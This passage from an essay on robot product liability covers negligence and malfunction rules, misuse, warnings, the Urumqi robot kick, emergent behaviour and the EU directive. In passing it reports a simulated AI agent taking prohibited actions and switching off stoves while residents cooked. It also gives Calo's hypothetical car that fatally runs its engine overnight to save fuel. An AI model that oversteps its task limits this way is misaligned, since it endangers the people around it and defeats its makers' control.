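Ramakrishnan, Geistfeld's fellow reporter at the American Law Institute, would instead add a malfunction rule to negligence law. A plaintiff who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. He reasons that a developer whose model fails so badly probably either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew about it and released the model anyway. In a stronger version of the rule, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

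He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. The first covers behaviour that closely resembles a human's and would be a serious wrong, such as a crime or an intentional tort, if a human did it. The second covers behaviour that violates a clear or concrete safety expectation of users or other people.

The comparison with human wrongdoing fits chatbots better than robots. Ramakrishnan's examples include a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide. A robot might qualify if it obeyed a teenager's order to push his brother downstairs, or kept hold of someone who demanded to be let go. But most robot injuries will resemble clumsiness more than assault, so they would have to fit the definition based on safety expectations, which again depends on what people expect of robots.

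One argument for the rule is that plaintiffs may struggle to find experts. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent testers of AI models used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, and need the developers' permission to test new models. A possible objection is that less carelessness will be exposed if plaintiffs do not have to prove it. He replies that it is arguably wrong to place that burden on a victim with a strong claim for the sake of the public. He also expects plaintiffs to keep investigating, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase their damages.

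Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because a disaster could bankrupt the developer. Suppose, adapting his example, that a robot start-up worth $10 million can release its product cautiously or hastily, with a 1 per cent chance of disaster either way. The disaster would cost $20 million after a cautious release and $100 million after a hasty one. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it gains nothing from caution. Under negligence, a cautious company might survive by persuading a jury that it had taken reasonable care.

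Casey would rely on *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing itself speaks"), the negligence doctrine from which the malfunction doctrine developed. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a pedestrian. The court let the jury infer negligence, although the pedestrian could not show what had happened inside. Casey compares a robot's software to the inside of that warehouse. Investigators would not need to examine the software because the robot's sensors record the events leading up to the accident. If the records show that a person was careless, investigators would presume that the robot was not at fault. Otherwise, they would presume that it was, and the manufacturer could offer evidence to rebut that presumption.

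Casey supports this with California's reports of 86 accidents between 2014 and September 2018 in which a car was driving itself. Investigators resolved every one without access to the software, and found the car at fault in only two. None of them formally applied *res ipsa loquitur*. The record is encouraging, but traffic law made many of these cases easy, because a driver who runs into the back of a waiting car is usually to blame. There are no comparable rules for accidents in kitchens. Casey's process of elimination also works less well when nobody was careless, which could easily happen in an accident involving a toddler, a watchful parent and a reasonably safe robot.

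### The tea robot under each rule

Suppose that the robot in the tea case was new, was running the released policy and had kept complete records.

| Rule | What the child's lawyers would have to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect, section 2(a) | The robot differed from its intended design | The claim fails |
| Section 2(a), with "do not hurt people" as the intended design | The robot scalded the child | The claim succeeds |
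| Malfunction doctrine, section 3 | Such spills ordinarily result from a defect, and later causes do not fully explain this one | The claim probably fails, because careful people also spill tea and the robot is available for inspection |
| Geistfeld's tort warranty | The robot was more dangerous than adequately warned consumers would expect | Depends mainly on the warning |
| Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule | The robot violated a clear safety expectation | May reach a jury, where the maker could defend itself with its test results |
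| Casey's use of *res ipsa loquitur* | The robot's records do not show that a person was to blame | Probably reaches a jury if the parent was careful, with the same defence for the maker |

The negligence rules give a maker reason to test its robot around toddlers and hot drinks and to keep the results. A model bill for frontier AI from the Future of Life Institute (2026) also lists pre-deployment testing among the factors for deciding whether an AI model is defective. Geistfeld's warranty adds a reason to measure how often the robot spills, so that the maker can warn buyers accurately. But an engineer could not use any of these rules to work out how many spills are too many. Only the ordinary manufacturing-defect rule leads directly to something an engineer can build, a check that each robot matches the released version.

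## Foreseeable use, misuse and warnings

Under the Third Restatement, courts judge a product's design and warnings by the uses that its maker intended or should reasonably have foreseen, including foreseeable misuse. Speeding is a misuse of a car, for example, but every carmaker knows that drivers speed. Makers do not have to guard against every conceivable abuse, partly because all buyers would have to pay for the precautions.

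Misuse that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen usually defeats a claim. If the misuse was foreseeable, the claim can proceed, although in most states the jury can reduce a careless plaintiff's damages.

### Where courts draw the line

In 1969, two teenage girls in Maryland tried to scent a lit candle with cologne. One poured it onto the candle below the flame, and it caught fire and burned the other, who was standing nearby. In *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), Maryland's highest court held that a jury could find that the manufacturer should have expected its flammable cologne to come near a flame in somebody's home and should have warned about it, even if the manufacturer did not foresee this exact accident.

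In *Daniell v. Ford Motor Co.* (1984), a woman who intended to kill herself climbed into the trunk of a Ford sedan and closed the lid. She survived nine days inside, then sued Ford because the trunk had no internal release. A federal judge in New Mexico rejected the claim, holding that Ford could not have foreseen this use and had no duty to design for it or warn about it.

Whether a use counts as foreseeable depends heavily on how broadly the judge describes it. The same event can be described as an adult deliberately shutting herself in a car trunk, which is hard to foresee, or as a person getting trapped in one, which is not. After several children died in car trunks, federal regulators required new cars to have an internal trunk release from 2001.

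A maker can sometimes escape liability even for misuse it could have predicted. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through the hole. New York's highest court held that the machine's maker was not liable for such a substantial alteration, despite evidence that it could have expected one. Other states are more willing to hold makers liable for foreseeable alterations.

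### A machine with no list of uses

Foreseeable use normally limits what a safety specification has to cover. The designer of a lawnmower can list mowing on a slope, mowing in reverse, hitting a stone, and reaching under the deck to clear wet grass. The list is long but finite, and the designer can derive a hazard and a test from each entry.

A robot that accepts any spoken instruction nearly removes this limit, because its owner can ask for anything, in any room, with anyone nearby. A company that advertises this versatility, as 1X does, can hardly call an unlisted chore misuse. The reasoning in *Moran* weakens the misuse defence further, because a jury could ask whether the maker should have expected someone to have the robot carry something hot near people, without having to find that tea in particular was foreseeable.

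A list of forbidden movements would not restore the limit. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* notes that pouring from a kettle takes the same tilt and trajectory whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

A maker could sell a robot with a narrower range of uses, such as Weave's fingerless Isaac 1. The maker of a more versatile robot could list hazards such as heat, blades, heavy loads, crushing and falls, instead of listing chores. There are far fewer kinds of household hazard than possible instructions, and *Moran* suggests that courts expect makers to foresee dangers at about this level of generality.

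### From vague orders to deliberate abuse

AI Frontiers' *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* asks whether an owner who gave a vague command might be liable for an injury. The owner's share of the blame should usually be small. If someone says "clear the table" and the robot swings a pot of hot soup over a seated child, the owner has used the robot as its maker intended. People speak vaguely, so a robot that takes spoken orders has to choose a safe interpretation or ask what the person means.

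Orders from children are also foreseeable. In *Spruill v. Boyle-Midway* (1962), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against a furniture-polish company after a 14-month-old died from drinking its polish. The court held that a company selling a product for the home must anticipate the risks normal in a home, even though polish is not intended for drinking. A robot's maker should therefore expect a six-year-old to ask for the scissors. The maker should also expect children to break rules. In 2022 a chess-playing robot in Moscow broke a seven-year-old opponent's finger, and the organisers blamed the boy for moving too soon. According to Monash Lens' *A robot breaks a seven-year-old’s finger*, the manufacturer would ordinarily be liable for such an injury under Australian law.

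A task that the manual excludes is harder to judge. If the manual forbids lifting people but the robot lifts an elderly man out of the bath when his daughter asks, the maker could argue that she misused it. Her lawyers would reply that a robot that accepts a task appears able to do it, and that the maker should have expected tired relatives to ask. The maker would have a stronger defense if the robot had refused and she had bypassed the refusal.

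A maker's liability for deliberate abuse depends on the kind of abuse. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes Japanese research on children who mistreated a robot, so makers should foresee shoves and kicks and ensure that the robot doesn't topple onto another child. If a teenager ordered a robot to push his brother downstairs, the brother would have a plausible design claim, because a robot that understands the order could refuse it at little cost. The maker of a kitchen knife, by contrast, is not liable for a stabbing, since no practical design would stop a knife from cutting a person. The robot maker's defence would be strongest against an owner who had replaced the safety controller's software to get a stronger grip, at least in a state that follows *Robinson*.

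### Warnings and operating limits

A maker can try to narrow a robot's uses by stating operating limits, the only conditions in which people should use it. Hill Dickinson's *Humanoid robots and the law* (2026) reports that 1X restricts its robots from handling heavy, sharp or hot objects, which would rule out carrying boiling water. A limit that appears only in the manual is a kind of warning. A product has a warning defect, even if its design is sound, when the maker left out a reasonable warning that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

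The Second Restatement let sellers assume that users would read and follow warnings, and did not treat a product as defective if it was safe when used as directed. The Third Restatement rejects that rule and requires makers to design out a risk when they reasonably can, instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place.

The Texas Supreme Court followed this approach in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic had put a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, despite a prominent label warning against this, and the tyre exploded. The court still upheld the finding of a design defect because a stronger bead, the wire-reinforced edge that grips the rim, was available and would probably have prevented the explosion.

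A maker generally has no duty to warn about dangers that are obvious or widely known. But in a design claim, most courts treat obviousness as only one factor. In *Calles v. Scripto-Tokai* (2007), a three-year-old girl started a fire with a utility lighter that had no child-resistant catch, and her twin sister died. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a jury should weigh the lighter's risks against its benefits, even though the danger of fire was obvious.

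Buyers of the tea robot will know that boiling water burns, but they may not realise that the robot sometimes fails to notice a toddler, so the maker should warn them about that. A manual with a separate warning for every possible chore would be too long for most owners to read. The robot could instead speak the relevant warning when its owner asks for tea.

### "Do not use near children"

A warning not to use the robot near children could protect the maker of a factory robot, but it would do little for the maker of a home robot. Many buyers have children, and if the advertisements show a family kitchen, using the robot near children is part of its intended use. Parents could comply only by putting the robot away whenever a child was around. A narrower limit, such as not having the robot carry hot liquids while a child is in the room, would be easier to follow, although some parents would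 forget.

Whether the robot must enforce that limit depends on how well it could do so. In the invented figures for the tea robot, expected scald harm was $250 per robot. Suppose that a warning prevents 40 per cent of it, leaving $150. The maker could also program the robot to refuse hot liquids whenever it recognises a child, at a cost of $60 per robot, including the inconvenience of false alarms. If this prevents a share q of the remaining harm, the precaution is worth its cost when

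q × $150 > $60,

or when q is more than 40 per cent. If the robot recognises children in time to prevent 90 per cent of the remaining harm, enforcement removes $135 for $60, so the maker cannot rely on the warning alone. At 30 per cent, it removes only $45, and the risk-utility test does not require it. As robots' vision improves, makers will have to enforce more of the limits that they now print in manuals.

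A maker whose robot has a poor vision system would still have to consider simpler measures. The robot could ask during setup whether children live in the home and, if they do, require an adult's code before carrying anything hot. That would not protect a visiting child, but it would cost very little. A maker that printed the limit and did nothing to enforce it would have given the plaintiff written evidence that it foresaw the danger.

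### People who never saw the warning

A warning to the owner protects visitors only if the owner acts on it. CLM, a trade magazine, describes a hypothetical case in which a home robot misreads a child's movement and cuts the child's face, leading to claims for both defective design and failure to warn. If the child is a guest, neither the child nor the parents will have read the manual, so they will have had no chance to avoid the danger or to decide whether the robot was worth the risk.

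Under the Third Restatement, a maker may need to warn people other than buyers and users if they can reduce the risk. For example, a robot could announce that it is carrying something hot. An adult visitor could then pick up a toddler, but the toddler could not respond alone. Nor would a printed warning have helped the 16-month-old boy whom a 300-pound security robot reportedly knocked down at a California shopping centre in 2016. According to Farber (2016), his mother told a local broadcaster that the robot had kept moving. The maker, Knightscope, said that the boy had run into the robot and that it had stopped.

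If an owner ignores a clear warning and a guest's child is hurt, the maker will blame the owner. In some states, the jury could assign the owner part of the fault, and the child might have to collect that share from the owner. The maker would still be liable for a design it could reasonably have made safer.

### The robot kick in Urumqi

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, in north-western China, kicked a boy in the stomach. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as probably a Unitree G1 and records that the cause was not established. Many children were watching from close by with no rigid barrier, according to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) in China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊). TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reported that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his parents went to the police. His mother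 complained that staff were slow to respond, according to The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026).

Accounts differ on how the boy came within reach of the robot. TechRadar's *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, a column based on the video, describes the robot dancing down an aisle of children. Lim's *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (2026) relays a Korean news agency's account that the boy leaned in close. The Russian state outlet RT en Español reports in *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) that the parents said staff were controlling the robot. TechRadar adds that such robots usually combine remote control with pre-set moves. The kick was therefore probably part of a routine and may not have involved any unforeseen behaviour.

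In *When a Robot Kicks a Child*, a post on KU Leuven's CiTiP blog, Nisevic and Ge (2026) ask why the robot was able to hurt a child at all. They suggest inadequate perception, badly set safety limits and a lack of meaningful human control as possible causes.

Reports of the Urumqi accident do not establish whether the floor was marked, but other accidents suggest markings would have been weak protection. At a shopping centre in Linyi in March 2026, staff put up a cordon and repeatedly told people to keep back. A boy crossed it anyway and was hit by a robot's leg, according to the business outlet Yicai (第一财经) in *湖北襄阳等地机器人表演伤人 谁该为安全兜底？* (2026). In Chengdu that February, a robot left its planned path and knocked down an elderly spectator, which could have happened even if the spectator had been standing behind a line. A rigid barrier would probably have prevented the Urumqi kick, whether it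 was the boy or the robot that had moved closer.

Supervision seems to have mattered more. If staff were running the performance, someone started or allowed a spinning kick with children within reach. A former robot-rental worker told 第一财经 that operators need no licence and that quick learners can learn the controls in an hour or two. In a similar accident at a science museum in Xiangyang in November 2025, a five-year-old girl lost four teeth. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance, while her mother said the girl had been standing still and there was no barrier, cordon or attendant (紫牛新闻, *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落*, 2026). The robot was still in rehearsal, and the family later settled, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026).

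It is unclear what the Urumqi robot could sense or whether it was using its sensors to look for people. The company that rented out the Linyi robots said the robots could not stop a move in time after receiving a command. Zhou Di, an engineer interviewed by 第一财经, warned that crowds easily block a robot's sensors and that at many shows nobody reduces the robot's force or range of motion. Sensing would therefore be most useful before a kick begins. A maker could require the robot to confirm that nobody is within its leg's reach, plus a margin, and not to kick if its sensors cannot cover the whole area. This check would not depend on the operator's judgment, and engineers could test it with child-sized dummies.

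Luo Sikai, a Chinese lawyer, told 第一财经 that the operator would be directly liable in such cases, and that the robot's manufacturer would not have to pay unless there was evidence of a defect. In an American court, the boy's lawyers would probably sue both. The manufacturer might argue that it had told professional operators to keep spectators away. But children are an obvious audience for a dancing robot, and the lawyers could propose the check before each kick as a safer design. They would also ask what distance the manufacturer had specified. The manager of another park's robots told 中国新闻周刊 that the industry still did not know how far away children should be.

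## Emergent behaviour and unforeseeable risk

The robot in Urumqi was probably performing a prepared routine. Courts will find it harder to deal with emergent behaviour, which arises from training or new situations without any designer having written it in or predicted it. Nobody writes a learned policy's movements line by line, so a movement counts as emergent mainly because nobody predicted it.

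In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), an early examination of this problem, law professor Ryan Calo prefers the term "emergence" to "autonomy" because "autonomy" suggests that a robot decides or intends something. He compares emergence to the way ants accomplish complicated tasks by following simple rules. He also stresses that designers want emergence because it lets a user set a goal without programming every step. For example, a robot that makes tea without having been programmed for that task shows useful emergent behaviour.

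### Four meanings of emergence

The word covers at least four different things, which a court would have to keep apart.

In an unfamiliar scene, the cameras supply images unlike those in the training data, and the policy can compute a bad movement. For example, a robot trained with metal kettles might grip a glass one too hard.

A robot can do what its owner asked in an unexpected and unwanted way. For example, a robot told to clear the table quickly might sweep the plates into a bin.

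Parts that work well alone can fail in combination. *RobustVLA* (2025) found that small motor calibration errors or delays could cause large failures later in a task. A safety controller that freezes the arm on contact is usually helpful, but it might freeze the arm while it is holding a tilted kettle above a child. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) also notes that groups of language-model agents can create risks that a single agent does not.

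A robot's behaviour can change after sale, either because an update replaces its policy or because it keeps learning in the home. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), two rounds of further learning raised a real robot's success at taking a carrot off a moving conveyor from 32 to 42 out of 50 attempts. Such changes are usually improvements, but tests of the old policy are weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

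### How trained policies fail in new conditions

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on simulated tabletop tasks, then changed one thing at a time, such as the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction or the layout of the objects. One model, π0, completed 94 per cent of the unchanged tasks, but 16 per cent after the camera moved and 7 per cent when the arm started from a different pose.

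Rewording the instruction hurt performance less, apparently because some models were ignoring it. On one set of tasks, the model OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction. When asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, models still tended to go for the soup. An owner who asked a robot running such a model for the cold jug might get the kettle instead.

Later models have different weaknesses. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) ran 28 simulated tasks under 19 kinds of change, with 200 attempts at each. Rewording the instructions cut the success rate of a two-armed version of π0.5, a newer model, by 64 per cent, although its normal rate was only about 13 per cent. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) performed no worse with reworded instructions, but completed only 10 per cent of tasks after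 the camera moved. *WLA³* (2026) reports 82 per cent average success on a real robot with objects moved and the lighting and background changed, about 16 points better than π0.5. Performance is improving quickly, but tests should still obviously include moved cameras and objects.

A robot can complete a task but do it unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated runs of 24 policies for events such as contact above 200 newtons, a carried object tilting more than 15 degrees, or a nearby object moving more than 5 millimetres. Fifteen policies succeeded in over 90 per cent of tabletop runs, yet they broke a safety rule in 18 to 28 per cent of runs. In kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 per cent of the successful runs broke a rule. The scenes contained no people, and some violations would not matter in a home, such as moving a salt shaker 5 millimetres, although tilting a full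 kettle by 15 degrees could be dangerous.

*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI model directing a simulated robot in different homes. The robot had ready-made skills, so the experiment tested the model's decisions and not the robot's movements. In the original house, the model never took an action that the rules of a task prohibited. In ten other homes, it took prohibited actions in 15 of 174 runs, and it switched off the stove in seven of the eight homes where a resident was cooking. On tasks matched across the homes, its success rate fell from 60 per cent in the original house to 42 per cent in the others. A maker that had tested the model only in the original house would have seen none of the prohibited actions, although the study covered a single model with one run per task in each home.

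### The argument that emergent behaviour escapes liability

After an accident, a robot maker's lawyers might argue as follows:

- A maker is liable for a design only if the risk was foreseeable.
- Nobody foresaw this behaviour, because it emerged from training.
- Therefore the maker is not liable.

Negligence law and section 2(b) of the Third Restatement generally limit liability to foreseeable risks, but some other tests do not. *Barker* allows a design to be judged in hindsight, and a car that explodes at a stoplight fails the consumer expectations test whether or not an engineer could have predicted the explosion.

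*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives some technical support to the premise that nobody foresaw the behaviour, because it describes failures that designers may find difficult or impossible to anticipate. However, courts ask what the maker should have foreseen, and the comments to section 2 treat a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. A maker that never tested its robot in a second kitchen may honestly say that it did not foresee the robot turning off the stove, but testing in ten more simulated homes was enough to reveal that behaviour.

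It is harder to say how much testing is reasonable. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, ran 2,331 trials on a physical robot, covering only three tasks and varying only the object's position, table height and camera viewpoint. They consider it impossible to test every combination of real conditions, and report that researchers usually run fewer than 15 trials per task. Even with 15 trials, a policy that fails 18 per cent of the time has about a one in twenty chance of showing no failures. Liao and colleagues used a statistical model to choose the most informative next trial, which typically saved 20 to 40 trials out of 100. A jury could reasonably expect a company with thousands of robots in homes to do at least this much.

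Testers can also miss hazards by deciding too early what to look for. *SafeCasa* (2026) identified four types of risk by watching 100 runs of a trained policy, but labelling a larger set of runs revealed unsafe behaviour that fitted none of the four. A maker that keeps watching its robots should therefore expect to find hazards missing from its original list.

Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law cannot cover behaviour that no reasonable test would have revealed, because a court could not name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can itself be careless, even if current science cannot predict the harmful behaviour. For example, if a robot behaves unexpectedly in one out of ten new kitchens, its maker knows enough to keep it from carrying boiling water, even without being able to predict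 what it will do next. This argument is less useful when the maker had no sign of a substantial risk.

### Calo's hybrid car

Calo thinks emergent behaviour makes foreseeability harder to apply. Tort law uses foreseeability to decide who is at fault, but the designers of an emergent system intend it to behave unpredictably. He worries that some accidents will have a victim but nobody the law can hold responsible.

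In a later column for Communications of the ACM, he imagines a driverless hybrid car whose software is allowed to experiment with ways to save fuel. The software finds that the car is more efficient if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs the petrol engine overnight in the garage. The fumes kill everyone in the house. The designers had foreseen crashes and empty fuel tanks, but they say they never imagined carbon monoxide poisoning.

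According to Calo, even strict liability might not help the victims' relatives, because courts still require the category of harm to be foreseeable. He cites *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.*, a 1954 Washington case in which vibrations from blasting led mink on a nearby farm to kill their young. A company that uses explosives is strictly liable if it damages a building, but the court held that this company was not strictly liable for the mink, because frightening animals is not the kind of danger that makes blasting so hazardous.

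The hybrid car may be an easier case than Calo suggests. Engineers know that petrol engines produce carbon monoxide, and people have died after leaving keyless cars running in attached garages. A jury could well find that poisoning is a foreseeable danger of any car that can start its own engine.

Other scholars think the problem is more ordinary. Jack Balkin's *The Path of Robotics Law*, a response to Calo posted by Stanford CIS, treats it as a question of how to divide responsibility among the people involved. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that general tort principles are as ready for AI as they were for earlier inventions. Both scholars are probably right about most robot accidents, because courts have long allowed people to recover damages for foreseeable harm that came about in a bizarre way.

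### How broadly to describe the accident

In *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), a young man was cleaning coin-operated machines with gasoline in a small room where a gas heater burned with an open flame. A rat ran out of one machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back, igniting the fumes. The explosion killed him. Mississippi's highest court upheld a verdict against his employer because the employer should have foreseen that using gasoline near a flame could cause an explosion, even though nobody could have predicted what the rat would do.

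The same reasoning would apply to the robot that scalds a toddler while carrying tea, but, as with misuse, the result depends on how broadly the judge describes what happened.

| Description | Foreseeable when the robot was sold? |
|---|---|
| The robot scalded someone | Yes, if it can carry a kettle |
| It spilled boiling water on a toddler who walked up to it | Almost certainly |
| It mistook the toddler's reflection in the kettle for another person and swung the kettle towards the real child | Perhaps, after extensive testing with shiny objects |
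| It made this exact sequence of movements | No |

Courts generally avoid describing an accident too narrowly or too broadly by asking whether the harm came from one of the risks that should have led the maker to choose a safer design. For the tea robot, that risk is boiling water near people, so it does not matter which odd movement caused the spill. The maker would prefer the narrowest description, but nobody can foresee the exact sequence of events in any accident, and makers would hardly ever be liable for a design if courts required them to. If the description were as broad as "someone suffered a loss", even the loss of the mink in *Foster* would have been foreseeable.

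A robot's errors in unfamiliar scenes will nearly always cause a foreseeable category of harm, because the robot will still mostly drop, spill, squeeze or bump into things. Interactions between components will usually cause foreseeable categories of harm too. A robot that reaches a goal in an unexpected way is more likely to cause a new category of harm, because training may reward a method that the designers did not anticipate.

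A designer can therefore write requirements about harms without predicting movements. For example, a robot should never hold hot liquid above a person, whatever its task. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that household robots keep to specified safety requirements in unfamiliar situations, even when they cannot complete the task. It warns that existing protections can fail in these situations because a robot misreads the context, fails to account for an earlier event, or stops in a dangerous way. Engineers would need to test both the policy and the protections in unfamiliar scenes.

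### The time of sale and the state of the art

Under section 2 of the Third Restatement, a product counts as defective only if the defect existed "at the time of sale or distribution". A plaintiff therefore cannot win merely by showing that engineers found a better design after the sale. The legal term "state of the art" refers to what was technically known and feasible when the product was sold. Some states make it a formal defence, while others treat it only as evidence about whether the risk was foreseeable and a safer design was available.

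*Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* (1980) concerned a fishing boat that hit a stump, threw its driver into the water, then circled back and killed him with its propeller. His family argued that the boat should have had a switch that stops the motor when the driver falls out. The seller offered evidence that such switches were not yet on the market when it sold the boat, and the Texas Supreme Court held that the jury could consider this.

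The state of the art is different from industry custom, and following custom was no excuse in *The T.J. Hooper*. Published research helps to show what was knowable. After Fei and colleagues published their results in 2025, a company could hardly claim that nobody knew moving a camera might disable a learned policy, though it could still argue that nobody had found a fix.

A state-of-the-art argument also depends on which tasks the maker lets the robot do. If no robot sold in 2026 could reliably recognise a toddler, the maker could not have given its robot that ability. But it could have programmed the robot not to carry hot liquids, and a jury could weigh that option under the risk-utility test.

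### Updates and duties after sale

A home robot may receive a new control policy every month, so it is not obvious which date a jury should use when deciding what was known about a risk. Suppose a maker sells a robot in January, sends out a new policy in September, and the robot scalds a child in October. If the September policy caused the spill, the child's lawyers would argue that the jury should use what was known in September. That argument seems strong for the policy but not for the motors and sensors, which date from January.

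This could give a maker a reason to stop updating its robots, because an old policy would keep its original date. A maker's duties after sale limit that advantage. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), the company learned that the power brakes on some Buicks could fail. It told dealers to repair the cars that came in, but did not warn the owners. Michigan's highest court held that the company should have warned them.

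Section 10 of the Third Restatement now states a general duty to warn after sale, although not every state has adopted it. The duty applies when a reasonable seller would give a warning, which depends on four conditions:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people who need the warning, and they are probably unaware of the risk.
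- The warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

These conditions could be difficult to meet for a lawnmower that has changed hands twice, but are much easier for a robot that connects to its maker's servers every night and can speak the warning aloud.

A seller's duty to warn does not include a duty to repair. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered a recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. The drafters worried that companies would face enormous costs if every safety improvement obliged them to recall older products. That reasoning is less convincing when the maker can correct a fault overnight with a software update, though even a cheap update would need testing for side effects. It is unsettled whether American courts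 will recognise a duty to update.

A robot that learns on the device can also become dangerous after it is sold. Suppose an owner praises a robot for bringing tea quickly, and it gradually learns to cut through the corner where a toddler plays. If it hurts the child, the child's lawyers could argue that the design was defective from the start because it put no limit on what the robot could learn. The maker might say that the robot was safe when sold and that the owner changed it, but the maker designed it to learn from praise and could have foreseen that owners would praise speed. European law deals more directly with products that keep learning. An American maker could protect itself by having each robot rerun a fixed set of safety tests in simulation before using anything it has learned.

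### The disincentive to test

Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage companies from looking for risks, even though a duty to know about risks is meant to encourage it. If someone is injured, their lawyers can use records of the search to show that the company knew of the danger. He finds this especially troubling for advanced AI, because most of the expertise needed to understand the risks is inside the companies.

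The standard reply is that failing to test is itself a breach of duty. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an insulation worker with asbestosis and mesothelioma sued several makers of asbestos products. A federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert in its field, keep up with research and test its products. The companies could not escape liability by failing to study how their products affected the people who worked with them.

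This reply works well for obvious tests, such as trying the robot around toddlers and hot drinks, but less well for unusual tests that only the maker's engineers would think of. If they never run such a test, an outsider may never learn that the test was possible. Liability may therefore encourage expected tests while discouraging the exploratory ones that would reveal emergent behaviour.

### Whether stricter liability would help

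If makers were strictly liable for every injury caused by a robot's behaviour, they would gain nothing by pleading ignorance of the danger. New Jersey's highest court used a similar argument in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), when it held asbestos companies liable for failing to warn of dangers even if nobody could have discovered them at the time. The judges expected this to encourage safety research. Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, a case about an antibiotic that discoloured a child's teeth, the same court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances and required the manufacturer to prove that information about the danger had not been available.

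Invented figures show when stricter liability would increase testing. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a policy has a hidden flaw that would cause $10 million of injuries across all the robots using it. A test costing $300,000 would certainly reveal the flaw, and retraining for $1 million would remove it. The average cost of testing is then

$300,000 + (0.2 × $1 million) = $500,000.

A maker that does not test should expect to pay 0.2 × $10 million × *s*, or $2 million × *s*, where *s* is the share of losses that victims recover. Testing is cheaper when *s* is more than 25 per cent. If victims recover only 20 per cent under negligence law, because they cannot show which test was missing, the maker saves money by not testing. If strict liability raises the share to 80 per cent, testing is clearly worthwhile.

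If removing the flaw would cost $12 million, however, the maker would rather pay for the injuries than retrain the policy, and the test would only create proof that it knew about the flaw. Viscusi's experiments suggest that jurors may punish a company for knowingly making that choice. Strict liability would not remove this reason to avoid the test, but the maker might still run it if a warning or a limit on the robot's tasks could cheaply prevent most of the injuries.

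Ramakrishnan concludes that the disincentive is worse under strict liability in one respect and under negligence in another. The difference may lie in what a company's records could be used to prove. Under negligence, a company has most to fear from evidence that it knew of a risk, whereas under strict liability it has more to fear from evidence that its product caused an injury, so it might keep fewer logs or look less hard for harm after sale. Neither rule would necessarily help the victims in a case like Calo's, because a court might still find the category of harm unforeseeable.

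Ramakrishnan would rather have legislatures increase the damages a developer pays after losing a lawsuit if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not employed independent experts to search for such risks. In a column in Communications of the ACM, Calo suggests that companies promise not to sue outside researchers who test their products in unusual situations. A robot maker could do this without a new law, but the researchers' findings would count as things it should have known.

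## European law and technical standards

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers robots first put on the European market after 8 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. Written with AI in mind, it directly addresses several questions that American courts have left open.

A directive takes effect through the laws of the member states, which had until 9 December 2026 to adopt them. In August, a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and five with no known public progress, including Spain and Greece. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). On 4 December, Austria's government still had no bill before parliament (Januschewsky,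 *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). So at least four states were ready, and a few others with bills due that autumn may have been. In a state that missed the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the Directive against a private company and has to rely on the older national law.

### Who is liable, and for what

Software is a product under the Directive, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A toddler scalded by a robot carrying tea could therefore claim against both the robot's maker and the company that supplied a defective learned policy as a component. If the robot's maker is outside the EU, the importer is liable too. Developers who release free open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a robot maker that builds such a model into its product is liable for the model's defects.

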